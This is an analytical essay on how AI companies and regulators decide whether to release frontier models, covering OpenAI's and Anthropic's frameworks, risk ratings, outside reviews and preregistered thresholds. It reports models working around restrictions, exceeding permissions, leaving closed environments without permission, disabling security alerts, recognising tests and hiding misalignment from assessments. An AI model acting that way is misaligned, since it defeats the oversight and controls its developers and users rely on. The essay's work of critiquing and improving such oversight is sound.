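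OpenAI moved in a similar direction but kept more of its thresholds. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, the company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and could release it only if every rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place. The 2025 version has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches a preset level on the automated tests, it may have crossed a threshold. An internal group then examines the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

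The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" but sets no pass mark. This category is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must use standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must document attempts to make the models misbehave. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk in advance and justify them, though they largely choose where to set them. They must also leave a margin for error, go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

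### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The problem was the model's persistence, which makes an agent more useful but also more likely to work around restrictions that block its task. Someone had to judge how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in exchange for the extra usefulness.

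The 2025 framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, not for a tendency to exceed instructions, so this decision would have required judgement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls the company's tests proxies and says that decisions about training and release draw on much more than scores from fixed tests. The other evidence includes observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and deliberate attempts to provoke misconduct.

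A score can leave out why a model failed. In one of OpenAI's cases, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, and the agent disabled security alerts because it misread the instruction as covering them. A count would record this as one failure, but a reviewer can identify the misreading, which calls for a different remedy than an attempt to avoid detection would.

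In a recent study, OpenAI found that models that often tried to guess what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluation awareness might suggest the opposite. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so a developer could use such a test to compare two models without trusting the failure rate it gives for either.

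OpenAI's decision is evidence that a company can choose to hold a model back. But outsiders also need to know how far unauthorised behaviour would have had to fall for OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI has since published system cards for GPT-6.2 that cover bypassing restrictions and exceeding permissions. Without a stated limit, a reader can't tell whether a later model was released because it behaved better or because OpenAI relaxed its standard.

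### Anthropic's "low" rating

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assessed the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems pursues aims its developer did not intend and makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic built its argument on eight claims:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that is, to be good at doing harm unnoticed.
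2. The expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects the model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in some contexts.
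6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown misalignment of the general kind.
7. The company has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Benchmark scores can support parts of this argument, but no score could establish Claim 7, because that claim is about whether the company has overlooked something.

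Claim 3 rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each kind alone, and "very unlikely" from all four together. Combining them is reasonable if no single fault weakens several of them. For example, if models recognise tests, both the current assessment and the reassuring experience with earlier models could be weaker evidence.

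Suppose the other evidence leaves a 10% chance of hidden misalignment. If an aligned model always passes the assessment and a misaligned one passes 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 3.2%. If a misaligned model recognises the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.1%. If safeguards would fail to stop a misaligned model 40% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1.3% in the first case and 3.6% in the second. A company willing to accept a 2% risk should release the model only in the first case, even though both risks might be described as "low".

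Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating from "very low", although the company thought the evidence could plausibly support "very low". It is hard to tell from the two reports which step of the argument had weakened, because Anthropic had reorganised it. In the February report, Anthropic put experience with earlier models under the first claim and the alignment assessment under the second, but in August it used both to support Claim 3.

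METR published an outside review in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. They could therefore test whether the argument was coherent, but had no separate access to the records behind it.

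METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the February report's conclusion but not the argument for it. A correct conclusion may be enough for a single release, but a company that keeps using a faulty method will eventually apply it to a dangerous model.

### Can a company explain away every warning?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He says a company can always convince itself if a release matters enough to it. He thinks the main purpose of the old safety levels was to constrain Anthropic by making it either keep a burdensome promise or admit to breaking it. He also complains that nothing in the new policy stops a release when the argument fails.

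The successive ratings show why critics worry. Bowman and colleagues called the risk from the models of summer 2025 very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 reached almost the same conclusion. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it needed to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August the rating became "low", and Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Each rating may have been right and each level of risk acceptable. But if Anthropic would have made the same decision whatever the rating, the assessment did not influence it.

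A company can wrongly dismiss a series of warnings even if its reason for dismissing each one is sound. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test gives a warning for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. After one warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is 31%, so the warning is probably a false alarm. After warnings from two tests like this, the chance is 64%, and after three it is 88%, provided the tests' errors are independent. A company that considers each warning separately, starting from 10% every time, will dismiss all three as probable false alarms.

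Defenders of discretion reply that companies set fixed thresholds before anyone knew what the test results would mean. A model may do well on a biology quiz without being able to help anyone make a weapon, and a threshold based on the quiz would impose costly, unnecessary safeguards. Even Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace of research proved ambiguous once its models came close to it. Dario Amodei, the company's head, defends the changes to the policy as necessary flexibility, according to thezvi.

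Amodei also points to cautious choices that cost the company money. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He estimates that the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Version 3 of the policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so its thresholds did not require the delay. This is good evidence that discretion can protect the public from a danger the rules omit, although it comes from Amodei, whose own discretion is in question.

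Written arguments can also reveal facts that a pass mark would not. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld.

Fixed rules also depend on the people who apply them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a change of culture. thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to get round a rule will manage it. But a company with a poor safety culture will also misuse discretion, and outsiders can notice a broken rule more easily than misused discretion.

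The defenders have a good argument against fixing a threshold years ahead, but it is much weaker against fixing one a week before a test, when the company has already designed the test and knows what it is meant to show.

### Committing before the results arrive

Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they see the data, so that they can't later pick whichever outcome looks best. A developer could similarly announce its rules for each release before testing the model. Suppose a test measures how often the model leaves a closed environment without permission. The developer could commit to delaying the release if this happens in more than 1% of runs, until it has found and fixed the cause. Between 0.2% and 1%, it would release the model only to selected customers. Below 0.2%, it would go ahead with the release unless other evidence pointed to serious danger.

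If the result is 1.4% but staff discover that the test was faulty, they should be able to depart from the plan as long as they give reasons, as US parole officials could with their grid. A developer that published its reasons would also build a record of exceptions. If it overrode nine unfavourable results in a row and no favourable ones, readers would have reason to suspect that it looked for faults only when it disliked the result.

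Outside evaluators can check whether a company kept to its plan, as long as they have enough access and can publish what they find. Anthropic's terms with METR changed during the autumn. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company could have vetoed their entire October review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In its November assessment of research speed, METR says that Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR says it could disclose whether this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing information, so readers of that assessment at least know that something is missing.

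Access helps little without enough people to use it. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who welcomes the access but says that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory. He contrasts them with the large resident teams that examine big banks. thezvi points out that Anthropic's Risk Reports come every three to six months while new models come about every two months, so outside reviews of those reports may arrive too late to affect a release. If an evaluator can only publish an opinion, the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

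Companies could also record their reviewers' forecasts and score them, as Meehl wanted for clinicians. Before a release, each reviewer would give a probability for each of several events that someone can check later, such as an outsider publishing a reliable way round the safeguards within 30 days. Brier scores would show whose forecasts were more accurate.

Identifying the better forecaster could take years. Suppose such events happen 10% of the time, and one reviewer always forecasts 10% while another always forecasts 30%. The first reviewer's average penalty is lower by 0.04, but the difference on a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.12. It takes roughly 36 independent forecasts for the gap to reach twice its standard error (2 × 0.12/√36 = 0.04). With a release every two months, that would take six years at one question per release, or one year at six unrelated questions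 per release.

Nobody can usefully score forecasts of a catastrophe against outcomes, because a reviewer who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 5% will usually both see nothing happen. Their records of forecasting more common failures are still relevant. If a fifth of the events a reviewer called "very unlikely" have happened, a company should be slow to rely on that reviewer when they call a catastrophe "very unlikely".
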